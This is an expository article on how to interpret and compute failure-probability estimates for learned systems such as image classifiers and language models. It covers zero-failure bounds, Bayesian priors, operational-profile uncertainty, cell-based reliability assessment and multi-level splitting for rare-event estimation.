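# Interpreting Estimated Failure Probabilities for Learned Systems

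## What a sampled failure probability measures

A failure probability is the chance that a system breaks a stated requirement on an input picked at random. Engineers have long used such probabilities for hardware, where parts wear out. They also apply to software that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules, such as image classifiers, driving systems and language models. Testers cannot check every input to such a system, so they run it on a sample, count the failures and publish a rate with a confidence level, for example "fewer than one failure in a thousand, with 95% confidence".

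Some industries are still deciding whether to require failure probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid them and require a rigorous development process instead. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets as well.

### The failure set and the input distribution

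Pai's example is a neural network that detects no-entry signs in video from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, to warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The network is a function f from input images to outputs (sign or no sign). A true function g, usually unknown, gives the correct output for every image. The *failure set* F contains every input on which f and g disagree or, more generally, every input on which the system violates its requirement.

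Once training has ended, f stays fixed and the same image always produces the same output. F is therefore a fixed set too, and an image that the network misreads today it will misread again tomorrow. The chance enters through the inputs. Let D be the *input distribution*, which gives each possible input its probability. The failure probability p is the share of D that falls in F:

p = Pr(x ∈ F) = the sum of D(x) over all x in F.

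Some systems behave randomly, as a language model does when it samples its next word. The definition still works if the random numbers the system uses count as part of the input.

A failure probability depends on both F and D, so p for the same network changes with D. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, therefore write it as p_D, and they let the analyst choose any D from which a computer can draw samples. In their main application, D covers small perturbations of a single image, so p is the share of slightly altered copies of that image that the network misclassifies. This does not predict how often the network will misclassify images in general. Such a prediction requires the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in actual use, which testers know only approximately.

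The choice of D also determines what counts as one input. Pai's network processes single images, the surrounding software confirms a sign from a window of 12 images, and the safety target Pai adopts for the component is 2 in 10,000 per flight. A failure rate per image differs from a rate per sign or per flight, and 12 images of the same sign are far from independent tests.

### Three different claims

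Readers can take a test report to support any of three claims: that no input fails, that p under D is below some limit b, or that the next real use will fail with probability q.

"No input fails" means that F is empty. One failed test refutes this claim, while passed tests can prove it only if they cover every input. Otherwise, a proof requires mathematical analysis of the function itself. Baluta and colleagues developed their sampling method because such analysis often timed out or gave inconclusive results on large networks in 2020.

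Even if p is below b under D, there may be a great many failures. If a trillion images are equally likely and p is one in a million, F contains a million images, and someone who searches for them deliberately may find one quickly. Baluta and colleagues illustrate the difference between p and the distance to the nearest failure with two classifiers around the same image. The one whose nearest misclassified point is farther away misclassifies more of the neighbourhood, so it ranks better by distance but worse by p. Distance matters more when an opponent picks the inputs, and p matters more when they are drawn at random.

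"The next real use will fail with probability q" is a forecast of a single event. If the system is deterministic, the next input either lies in F or does not, so q expresses ignorance about which input will arrive and which inputs F contains. To get q from test results, an assessor needs a D that matches the operational profile and a way to average over the possible values of p, since nobody knows p exactly. This uncertainty about p is called *second-order uncertainty*, to distinguish it from the chance of failure that p describes.

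### Bounds from tests without a failure

Random tests bear most directly on the claim that p is below b. Suppose that testers draw n independent inputs from D and the system passes on all of them. If each input fails with probability p, a clean run of n tests has probability (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, it gives 0.001. If p were any larger, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%. The result is a *confidence bound*, a limit produced by a procedure that is right in a stated share of repeated runs, here 95%.

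The rule has a long history in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, for series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below 0.001 after 2,995 tests without a failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) works this out for software that flags AI-written text, where a failure is a false alarm on a document written by a human. The same paper requires that testers fix n before they see any outcome, and that the documents be independent of one another and of the data used to fit the software. Including several documents by one author can break the independence. Testers who decide when to stop based on the results so far need a different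 formula.

Because the bound shrinks as 3/n, strict targets require many tests. Showing that a system meets Pai's 2 in 10,000 per flight would take about 15,000 independent flights without a failure, and showing one in a million would take about three million failure-free tests.

### When some tests fail

With k failures in n tests the same reasoning applies, except that the testers now ask how large p could be before k or fewer failures would have had less than a 5% chance. The answer, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson or exact binomial bound, is the largest p that satisfies

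Pr(K ≤ k) ≥ 0.05, where K is the number of failures in n tests with failure probability p.

Software computes it as the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. For n = 3,000 it comes to this:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Share that failed | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 |
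| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. To keep it below 0.001 despite one failure, the testers should have planned for about 4,740 tests. The upper limit also depends on whether a report gives a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes the two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. With zero failures, the upper limit of that interval is about 3.7/n, or about 0.0012 for 3,000 tests.

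Measuring a small p takes far more tests than bounding it. The natural estimate is k/n, and its typical error, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)), or roughly 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the required sample size as n = 1/(pδ²) for a relative error δ. At p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 tests, compared with 3,000 for the bound. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives a rule for engineers that a probability of 10^−r takes about 10^(r+2) runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the same figure for language models, with about 10^11 outputs needed to measure a probability of 10^−9 to within 10%.

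*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes a related distinction between seeing a rare output once and estimating how often it occurs. Seeing an event of probability 0.001 at least once, with 95% assurance, again takes 2,995 samples, because the same equation underlies the rule of three. Reliably estimating the event's probability takes orders of magnitude more samples.

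The kind of claim can change the number of samples needed just as much. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox for testing neural networks on random inputs. One of its methods estimates, to within 0.001 in either direction, the probability that the output stays inside a permitted region. This takes 3,800,452 samples at 99.9% confidence. Another method supports only the one-sided claim that this probability is at least 0.999, and takes 12,510 samples at the same confidence.

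### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

Running 3,000 tests without a failure does not establish that p is below 0.001 with probability 95%. A hypothetical population of systems shows why.

Suppose testers run 3,000 tests on each of 10,000 systems, and p is 0.0015 for 9,900 of them and 0.0001 for the other 100. About 110 of the worse systems pass every test by luck, since 0.9985^3000 is about 0.011, and about 74 of the better systems pass every test. The testers therefore report "p is below 0.001, with 95% confidence" for 184 systems, but this is true of only 74 of them, or 40%. The procedure still works as designed, because over all 10,000 systems, including the many whose failures led to a higher bound, the bound is wrong only for the 110 that passed by luck, about 1% of the total. If there were instead 9,900 of the better systems and 100 of the worse ones, more than 99.9% of the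 systems that passed every test would have p below 0.001.

The 95% describes the procedure before the data come in. What a particular result means afterwards also depends on what sort of systems people send for testing. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of reading the 95% as the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value. They quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed the theory, on whether that reading is correct: "The answer is obviously in the negative." Neyman meant the interval as a rule for behaviour with a controlled error rate. In the first discussion of his theory, the statistician Arthur Bowley objected that users would still want that probability, and that they could not have it without first judging which values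 were likely.

The misreading is common. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, studies in several countries have found it in every group they examined, including experienced, well-educated people. Even the correct reading has a condition. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% holds over repeated *valid* applications. The stated level no longer applies if the sampling was not random, or if someone chose the result for publication because it looked good.

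### What a prior adds

Bowley's missing ingredient is a *prior on the failure probability*, a statement of what an assessor believes about p before testing. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the test results to give a posterior distribution for p. A *credible interval* from that distribution contains p with a stated probability, given that prior and those results.

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n clean tests the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), so the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Its mean works out at

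(n + 1) × ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) × 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) = 1/(n + 2).

For 3,000 clean tests, the posterior mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.00033. If the inputs in use come from the same D, this is q, the probability that the next use fails. The posterior's 95th percentile is 0.001 to three decimal places, the same as the confidence bound. That agreement probably encourages people to read confidence as probability, but it comes from the uniform prior, which is an odd assumption because it gives a 50% chance, before any testing, that the system fails more than half the time.

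Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) found, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, that several priors statisticians regard as neutral give very different results when no event has occurred. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it halves the posterior mean to about 0.00017 and lowers the 95th percentile to about 0.00064.

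Their main example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and an assessor who expects the new one to be broadly similar can use a prior that reflects this. The 95th percentile then falls to 0.11% and the mean to 0.022%. This reduction comes entirely from the comparison with the old agent, so anyone who doubts the comparison should doubt the lower figures. For learned systems, which prior is justified and whether it should lean towards caution is a separate question.

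Winkler and colleagues also show what happens when someone uses a bound in place of a forecast. A screening programme for a rare genetic disorder had tested about 13,000 newborns, all correctly negative, when the daughter of one of the authors tested positive. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder is a little under 2%. With the posterior mean of 1/14,000 under the authors' own prior, it is about 5%. The bound deliberately overstates the false-positive rate, which lowers the estimated probability of the disorder, so a cautious estimate of p does not guarantee a cautious estimate of quantities computed from it.

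The posterior mean is enough to predict a single use, but forecasts for a whole fleet or a whole year need the full posterior distribution. Under the uniform prior, after n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m uses all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of another 3,000 uses without a failure is therefore about 50%. Treating p as known and equal to the posterior mean, 1/3,002, gives 37%. The results differ because all future uses share the same unknown p, so if p is lower than expected, all of them are safer.

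### Why p does not reveal the failure set

Even if p were known exactly, F, and therefore the true function g, would remain almost entirely undetermined, because p fixes only the total probability of F. With a million equally likely inputs and p = 0.001, F contains 1,000 inputs, and there are roughly 10^3,432 different sets of that size. The failures could be scattered at random, or they could be all the images taken in fog.

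A clean run of 3,000 different inputs rules out every candidate set that contains a tested input. This eliminates about 95% of the candidates, which restates the rule of three, and leaves about 10^3,431. Every untested input belongs to the same number of the remaining sets. The sample therefore supports a claim about how much of D fails, but by itself it gives no reason to suspect one untested input more than another.

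*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures concentrate in particular parts of the input space, so a model can have a low overall failure rate but a high rate on one kind of question. The paper uses this pattern by sampling more heavily where failures have turned up and then correcting for the imbalance. Any prediction about a particular untested input has to rest on the assumption that similar inputs tend to pass or fail together.

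### Three things called a prior

The literature uses the word "prior" for three different objects, which are easy to confuse. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), for instance, uses "prior distribution" for the distribution that generates the inputs. This *prior over inputs* is D. Pass and fail results do not update it, and checking whether it is right requires looking at how people use the system.

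The prior on the failure probability is a distribution over a single unknown number. Test results update it only through the number of tests n and the number of failures k, so a failure in fog changes it in the same way as a failure in sunshine.

A *prior over functions* assigns probabilities to the ways the system could behave across all its inputs, and so takes account of which inputs were tested. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outcomes. The Gaussian process is fitted to the tests so far and serves as a *surrogate model*, which takes little compute to run and predicts the system's behaviour on untested inputs. The paper specifies the distribution of inputs separately, in what it calls the operational model.

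A prior over functions, together with D, implies a prior on p, because each function has a failure set and therefore a failure probability. Different priors over functions can imply the same prior on p. For example, two assessors can hold identical beliefs about p while one expects failures to be scattered and the other expects them to cluster. If the network misses a sign in fog, only the second assessor has a reason to test more foggy images.

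## How test uncertainty and input uncertainty combine

To forecast failures in use, an assessor needs to know how often the system fails on each kind of input and how often each kind arrives (the operational profile). Both are uncertain because testers estimate the failure rates from a limited number of tests and the operational profile from usage logs, surveys or judgement.

### One clean test run, two kinds of input

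Suppose an image classifier classifies all 10,000 test images correctly, of which 9,900 show clear weather and 100 show fog. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability of 3/10,000, or 0.0003, for the whole run.

This bound holds in actual use only if fog makes up about 1% of the inputs there too. A classifier that is perfect in clear weather and wrong on 2% of foggy images would pass all 100 foggy tests with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the results do not rule it out. If fog makes up 5% of the inputs in use, this classifier's failure probability is 0.001, more than three times the bound.

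The testers can instead bound the failure rate in each kind of weather separately. If they compute both bounds at 97.5% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5%, so the pair holds with 95% confidence. For clear weather the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/9,900), or about 0.00037. For fog it is 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 0.036. With w as the share of fog in use,

p ≤ (1 − w) × 0.00037 + w × 0.036.

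With a fog share of w = 5%, the bound is 0.0022, about seven times the pooled bound, and fog accounts for more than 80% of it. If the share of fog could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the bound ranges from 0.0007 to 0.0040, even though the 10,000 test results are the same.

A range that wide for w is realistic. If 5 of 100 inputs logged in use are foggy, the exact 95% interval for the foggy share is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Putting the upper end into the formula gives p ≤ 0.0044. Three limits now have to hold at once, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the result is 92.5% rather than 95%.

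### A tighter bound, and where to add tests

Adding two separate bounds gives a looser bound than necessary, because the two failure rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. If they were, a clean run would have had a probability of only 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.0006. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this to get a tighter result. The paper is about nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when readings such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the protection system's failure probability was 0.001. The standard analysis of such tests assumes that each class of emergency has the same share in the tests as in operation.

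To drop that assumption, let class i have failure rate t_i, n_i tests and a share w_i of use. A clean run has probability equal to the product of the terms (1 − t_i)^n_i, which is never more than exp(−Σ n_i t_i). Any set of failure rates that gave the clean run at least a 5% chance therefore satisfies

Σ n_i t_i ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

The failure probability in use is Σ w_i t_i. To find the largest value that the constraint allows, treat the 3.0 as a budget. Raising t_i by one unit uses up n_i of the budget and adds w_i to the failure probability. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest ratio of w_i to n_i, which gives

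p ≤ 3.0 × max(w_i/n_i).

With fog at 5% of use, the ratio is 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for fog and 0.95/9,900, or about 0.0001, for clear weather. The bound is 0.0015.

| Share of fog in use | Sum of two 97.5% bounds | Bishop and Povyakalo's 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.0022 | 0.0015 |
| 10% | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |

Bishop and Povyakalo interpret the increase in the bound as a loss of relevant tests. A bound of 0.0015 is what 2,000 tests in the right proportions would have given, with the 100 foggy tests and 1,900 in clear weather. The other 8,000 clear-weather tests do not lower it. Another 900 foggy tests without a failure would bring the bound back to 0.0003 for any share of fog from 1% to 10%, and would add only 9% to the testing.

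The paper's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only 6 tests in the rarest. The bound on the failure probability is 0.001 if the classes occur in use in the same proportions as in the tests. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. An older formula, which the paper attributes to Ehrenberger, gives 0.0021 for this case, which badly understates the risk. Adding 300 tests in the rarest class keeps the bound at 0.0022 or below for errors of up to 10 percentage points in a class's share. These results hold only when no test fails. That restriction matters less than it seems in the nuclear setting, because engineers have to correct the software and restart testing after a failure.

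### Two limits on the effect of a changed distribution

The weather example has only two kinds of input, but two inequalities hold for any change in the input distribution. Suppose D changes to D′ while the system stays the same. Then the failure set F is unchanged, and the failure probability changes from p to p′.

One inequality uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single set of inputs. (It equals half the sum of |D′(x) − D(x)| over all inputs.) Since F is one of those sets, p′ − p cannot exceed the distance, and therefore

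p′ ≤ p + total variation distance.

The other inequality applies if no input is more than M times as likely under D′ as under D. Then D′(x) ≤ M·D(x) for every input, and adding this up over the inputs in F gives

p′ ≤ M·p.

Suppose fog goes from 1% to 5% of inputs while the mix of images within each kind of weather stays the same. The total variation distance is 0.04 and M is 5. With an original bound of p ≤ 0.0003, the additive bound is 0.0403 and the multiplicative bound is 0.0015. Bishop and Povyakalo's method also gives 0.0015, because it multiplies the original bound by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests, which here is also 5.

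For a small p, even slight doubt about D makes the additive limit very loose. If p is 0.0001 and the distance is 0.01, p′ could be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times the estimate. It would actually reach that value if 1% of use moved from inputs that the system handles correctly to inputs in F. The additive limit guarantees that p′ is at most twice p only if the distance is no more than 0.0001. Photographs vary in many ways, but even with only two kinds of input, estimating a share of about 5% with a standard error of 0.0001 takes a log of about 4.75 million inputs (0.05 × 0.95/0.0001²).

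The multiplicative limit keeps a small p small, but a valid M is hard to establish. If snow appears in use but had zero probability under D, no finite M exists. For such cases, the two limits combine into p′ ≤ M·p + s, where s is the share of use that falls on inputs whose probability has grown by more than a factor of M. With p = 0.0001, M = 5 and 1% of use on new kinds of input, the limit is 0.0105, and nearly all of it comes from the new inputs.

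M also has to hold for individual inputs, whose probabilities can change much more than the probability of a class such as "fog". If most of the foggy test images showed thin mist but the fog in use is dense, images of dense fog may have become 50 times more likely even though fog as a whole became only 5 times more likely. Any bound computed class by class, including Bishop and Povyakalo's, assumes that the test inputs in each class resemble the inputs from that class in use.

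### Multiplying an uncertain share by an uncertain failure rate

Bounds describe a worst case. An assessor who prefers a forecast and a measure of its second-order uncertainty needs a probability distribution for the share of fog, W, and another for the failure rate in fog, T. Fog then contributes WT to the failure probability.

If W and T are independent, the mean of WT is E[W]E[T] and the mean of its square is E[W²]E[T²]. Each mean square equals a variance plus a squared mean, so

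Var(WT) = (E[W]² + Var(W))(E[T]² + Var(T)) − E[W]²E[T]²
= E[W]²Var(T) + E[T]²Var(W) + Var(W)Var(T).

*On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) credits this formula, and a longer one for dependent quantities, to the statistician Leo Goodman. Goodman noted that a common approximation, which drops the last term, underestimates the variance.

The rule is easier to remember in terms of the *coefficient of variation*, or CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing the formula by E[W]²E[T]² and adding 1 gives

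1 + CV² = (1 + CV_W²)(1 + CV_T²).

In the example, T comes from 100 foggy tests without a failure. Under a uniform prior its mean is 1/102, or 0.0098, and its standard deviation is 0.0097, so CV_T is 0.99. W comes from the log with 5 foggy inputs out of 100. A uniform prior on W gives a mean of 6/102, or 0.059, and a standard deviation of 0.023, so CV_W is 0.39. The product has a mean of 0.00058, and

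1 + CV² = (1 + 0.155)(1 + 0.981) ≈ 2.29,

which makes its CV about 1.14 and its standard deviation about 0.00065. Clear weather adds another 0.0001 or so to the forecast. Fog therefore accounts for about 6% of the expected inputs and 86% of the expected failures.

Most of the uncertainty in WT comes from the tests. The term with Var(T) alone makes up 76% of the variance, while the term with Var(W) alone and the term that the approximation drops make up 12% each. If the assessor knew that the share of fog was exactly 0.059, the 95th percentile of fog's contribution would fall only from 0.00185 to 0.00172.

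More tests in fog would therefore help more than a longer log. A log of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them foggy, would lower the CV of the product to about 1.01. If the classifier instead passed 1,000 tests in fog, the product's mean and standard deviation would both fall about tenfold. Its CV would stay near 1.14, because under a uniform prior, the standard deviation of T is almost as large as its mean after a run with no failures, however long the run is.

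As usual, these figures depend on the prior. An assessor who cannot justify a single distribution for W can use a set of distributions instead, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does for language-model agents with a short usage log.

### When the share and the failure rate are related

Without independence, the mean changes as well as the variance:

E[WT] = E[W]E[T] + Cov(W, T).

Suppose the assessor does not know which of two airports will use the classifier and considers them equally likely. At the first, fog makes up 2% of images and is thin, and the classifier fails on 0.2% of the foggy images. At the second, fog makes up 10% of images and is dense, and the classifier fails on 1.8% of the foggy images. The mean of W is 6% and the mean of T is 1%, so their product is 0.0006. But the mean of WT is (0.00004 + 0.0018)/2, or 0.00092. If the first airport had the dense fog and the second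 had the thin fog, the mean of WT would be 0.00028.

Collecting the log and the test images separately makes the random errors in the two estimates independent, but it does not solve this problem, because W and T both still depend on the airport.

The shares of different kinds of input also depend on each other, because they add up to 1. *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, 2004) accounts for this in software made of several components, where the operational profile consists of the probabilities that control passes from one component to another. The probabilities of the transfers out of each component add up to 1, so the paper's formula for the variance of the system's reliability includes the covariances between them. *Total variance approach to software reliability estimation* (Adams, 1996) had already proposed confidence intervals that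 allow for uncertainty about the operational profile.

In the weather example, with failure rates T_clear and T_fog, the constraint gives

p = (1 − W)T_clear + W·T_fog = T_clear + W(T_fog − T_clear).

If the classifier fails equally often in both kinds of weather, the share of fog doesn't affect p, so uncertainty about that share adds no uncertainty to p. A calculation that treats the two weather shares as independent would still include some uncertainty from this source. More generally, a better usage log is useful only where failure rates differ between kinds of input.

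### Image classifiers assessed cell by cell

Sorting images into two kinds of weather is very coarse. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the inputs into thousands of small cells. It estimates each cell's share of use, W_i, and its failure rate, T_i, then multiplies the two and adds up the results, so that p = Σ W_i T_i.

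Their main example comes from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and a neural network sorts them into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to put an upper bound on the probability that the network misclassifies the next random point. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. Cells with sides of 0.004 divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The aim is that all points in a cell have the same correct label.
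2. Estimate each cell's share of use with *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. Repeating this on resampled data gives the variance of the estimate.
3. Give each cell a correct label. A cell that contains data takes the label of its data points. If those labels conflict, the cell counts as failing all the time. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself assigns most often to random points in the cell.
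4. Draw random points uniformly from each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
5. Add up the products and their variances.

The variance in the last step is the product rule summed over all cells:

Var(p) = Σ (E[T_i]²Var(W_i) + E[W_i]²Var(T_i) + Var(W_i)Var(T_i)).

Zhao and colleagues assume that all the shares and failure rates are independent, so the sum has no covariances. They concede that this assumption is hard to justify in practice. They also assume that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. Training data often are not, since developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from every class. A separate set of data from actual use would solve this, and it would not need labels. They treat p as normally distributed and set the 97.5% bound 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate.

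The method was applied to three sets of points, and a modified version was applied to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

| Data | Error rate on the test set | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Estimate of p | 97.5% bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
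| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | none |

In the Siemens example, a plain average over cells gives an estimate of 0.0030, and weighting the cells by their share of use raises it to 0.0049. The estimate rises because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the two classes, where the operational profile puts many points.

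However, the bounds for the three sets of points are hard to believe. In the Siemens example, the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the upper bound on p, and for the sparse points the error rate is almost ten times the bound. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the networks are robust to small changes in the input. But if the data are a sample from the operational profile, the error rate on the test set is a direct estimate of p, and a valid upper bound should rarely fall so far below it.

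Two of the assumptions probably contribute to this. One concerns the labels of empty cells. If the network misclassifies every point in an empty cell, the vote records the wrong label as correct, and the cell counts as free of failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the network does very badly in some regions.

Assuming independence makes the bound too narrow. The smoothing width in step 2 is 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimated shares of neighbouring cells depend on almost the same data and tend to be too high or too low together. The variance formula treats their errors as thousands of independent ones that mostly cancel out, which would explain why the bound is less than 0.2% above the estimate. The published table also seems to contain an error, because the column labelled as the variance reproduces the bounds only if its entries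 are standard deviations. If the value for the Siemens example is treated as a variance, the bound would be 0.0088, which is still less than half the error rate on the test set.

For images, the number of cells becomes unmanageable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2^784, or about 10^236, cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can turn them back into an image. They use 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and they divide this compressed space into cells. For the cells with the largest shares of use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, they measure how often the network misclassifies slightly altered versions of images from the cell. At the reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They leave out the variance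 for both, so neither estimate has a confidence bound.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that testers examine enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use, and cautiously assume that the network always fails on the rest. This adds 0.01 to p, the same amount as a total variation distance of 1%, so testers can't claim a failure probability near 0.0001.

The CIFAR-10 estimate of 0.234 is also almost three times the error rate on the test set. Much of the difference may come from the assumption that inputs are spread uniformly within a small region. Real photographs of the same object differ in lighting and angle, whereas the altered test images differ by random changes to their pixels. If the network handles changes in lighting and angle better than random pixel changes, 0.234 overstates how often it would fail in use. Zhao and colleagues say that the assumption needs justification in each application.

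In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method so that it produces confidence bounds for images. They pick k of the collected images at random, measure the failure rate t_i in a small neighbourhood of each and take a weighted average, Σ w_i t_i/Σ w_i, with weights from the estimated operational profile. They calculate the variance from how much the failure rates differ between the sampled neighbourhoods. They assume that errors in the individual weights and failure rates are negligible by comparison, which they consider reasonable if both estimators are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than the number of collected images.

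The resulting bound therefore leaves out uncertainty about the operational profile. As k grows, the bound approaches the estimate even if the weights come from a small or unrepresentative set of images. The weights also seem to count common inputs twice. If the collected images are a sample from the operational profile, as the paper assumes, common kinds of image are already more frequent in a random selection, and a plain average of the failure rates would be enough. Weighting that average by the profile gives common images too much influence, so the estimate is too low if the network fails mostly on rare ones.

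## Neural networks tested on random inputs

Cell-by-cell assessment requires a failure rate for each small region of inputs. A well-trained network may fail on fewer than one in a million inputs in a region, and plain random testing is very slow when failures are that rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted a faster sampling method from statistics to neural networks, and later researchers have tried to fix the method's weaknesses.

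They started from *formal verification*, in which a program tries to prove that no input in a region breaks a requirement. If a failure exists, the attempt ends without showing how common failures are. If none exists, the proof can take too long for a large network. Webb and colleagues estimate p instead. In most of their experiments, D is the uniform distribution over a region, such as all images whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of a given photograph by at most ε.

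### Multi-level splitting

The method needs a score h(x) that shows how close the network is to failing on input x, with failure at h(x) ≥ 0. For an image classifier, h(x) can be the network's output for the strongest wrong class minus its output for the correct class. *Multi-level splitting* then breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

p = Pr(h ≥ L₁) × Pr(h ≥ L₂ | h ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(h ≥ 0 | h ≥ L_(K−1)).

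With the settings that Webb and colleagues use most, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the level L₁ so that a tenth of the inputs score at least L₁. The first factor is then 0.1.
3. Discard the other 9,000 inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below L₁. The copies spread out and approximate a fresh sample from the part of D above L₁.
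5. Set L₂ in the same way and repeat until the level reaches 0. Multiply the factors.

If the network passes through six levels and 30% of the inputs then fail, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Each level takes about 10 million runs of the network, so the nine levels needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ take about 90 million. If the samples at each level were independent, the typical error would be √(9 × 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000)), or 9% of p. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision. The real error is larger because many samples start as copies of the same survivor and so are not independent. Webb and colleagues found that the estimates became biased when they kept many more than a tenth of the inputs at each level.

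### What an estimate of zero means

If the network has no failures in the region, the level never reaches 0, so the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a threshold, P_min. The running product can only fall, so the program stops and returns zero once the product drops below P_min.

A requirement with an estimated failure probability of zero is called "probably-unsatisfiable". The term comes from formal verification, where a requirement's violation is *satisfiable* if at least one input produces it. A non-zero estimate proves that the violation is satisfiable, because the program has found a failing input. An estimate of zero means only that the program found no failure before its running estimate fell below the cutoff P_min. It does not give the probability that the failure set is empty. It also does not guarantee that the true failure probability p is below P_min,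 since the running estimate can be wrong. Only a proof, or an exact computation of p for a network small enough to allow one, can show that p is zero.

### Agreement with formal verification

The first experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 requirements for the network had violations and the other 328 had none. Splitting gave the right answer for all 500, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the violations of eight requirements.

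Webb and colleagues then estimated failure probabilities for image classifiers, the largest with about two million parameters. Their estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

| Network | Plain samples per estimate | Time, plain sampling | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | 10 billion | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
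| MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
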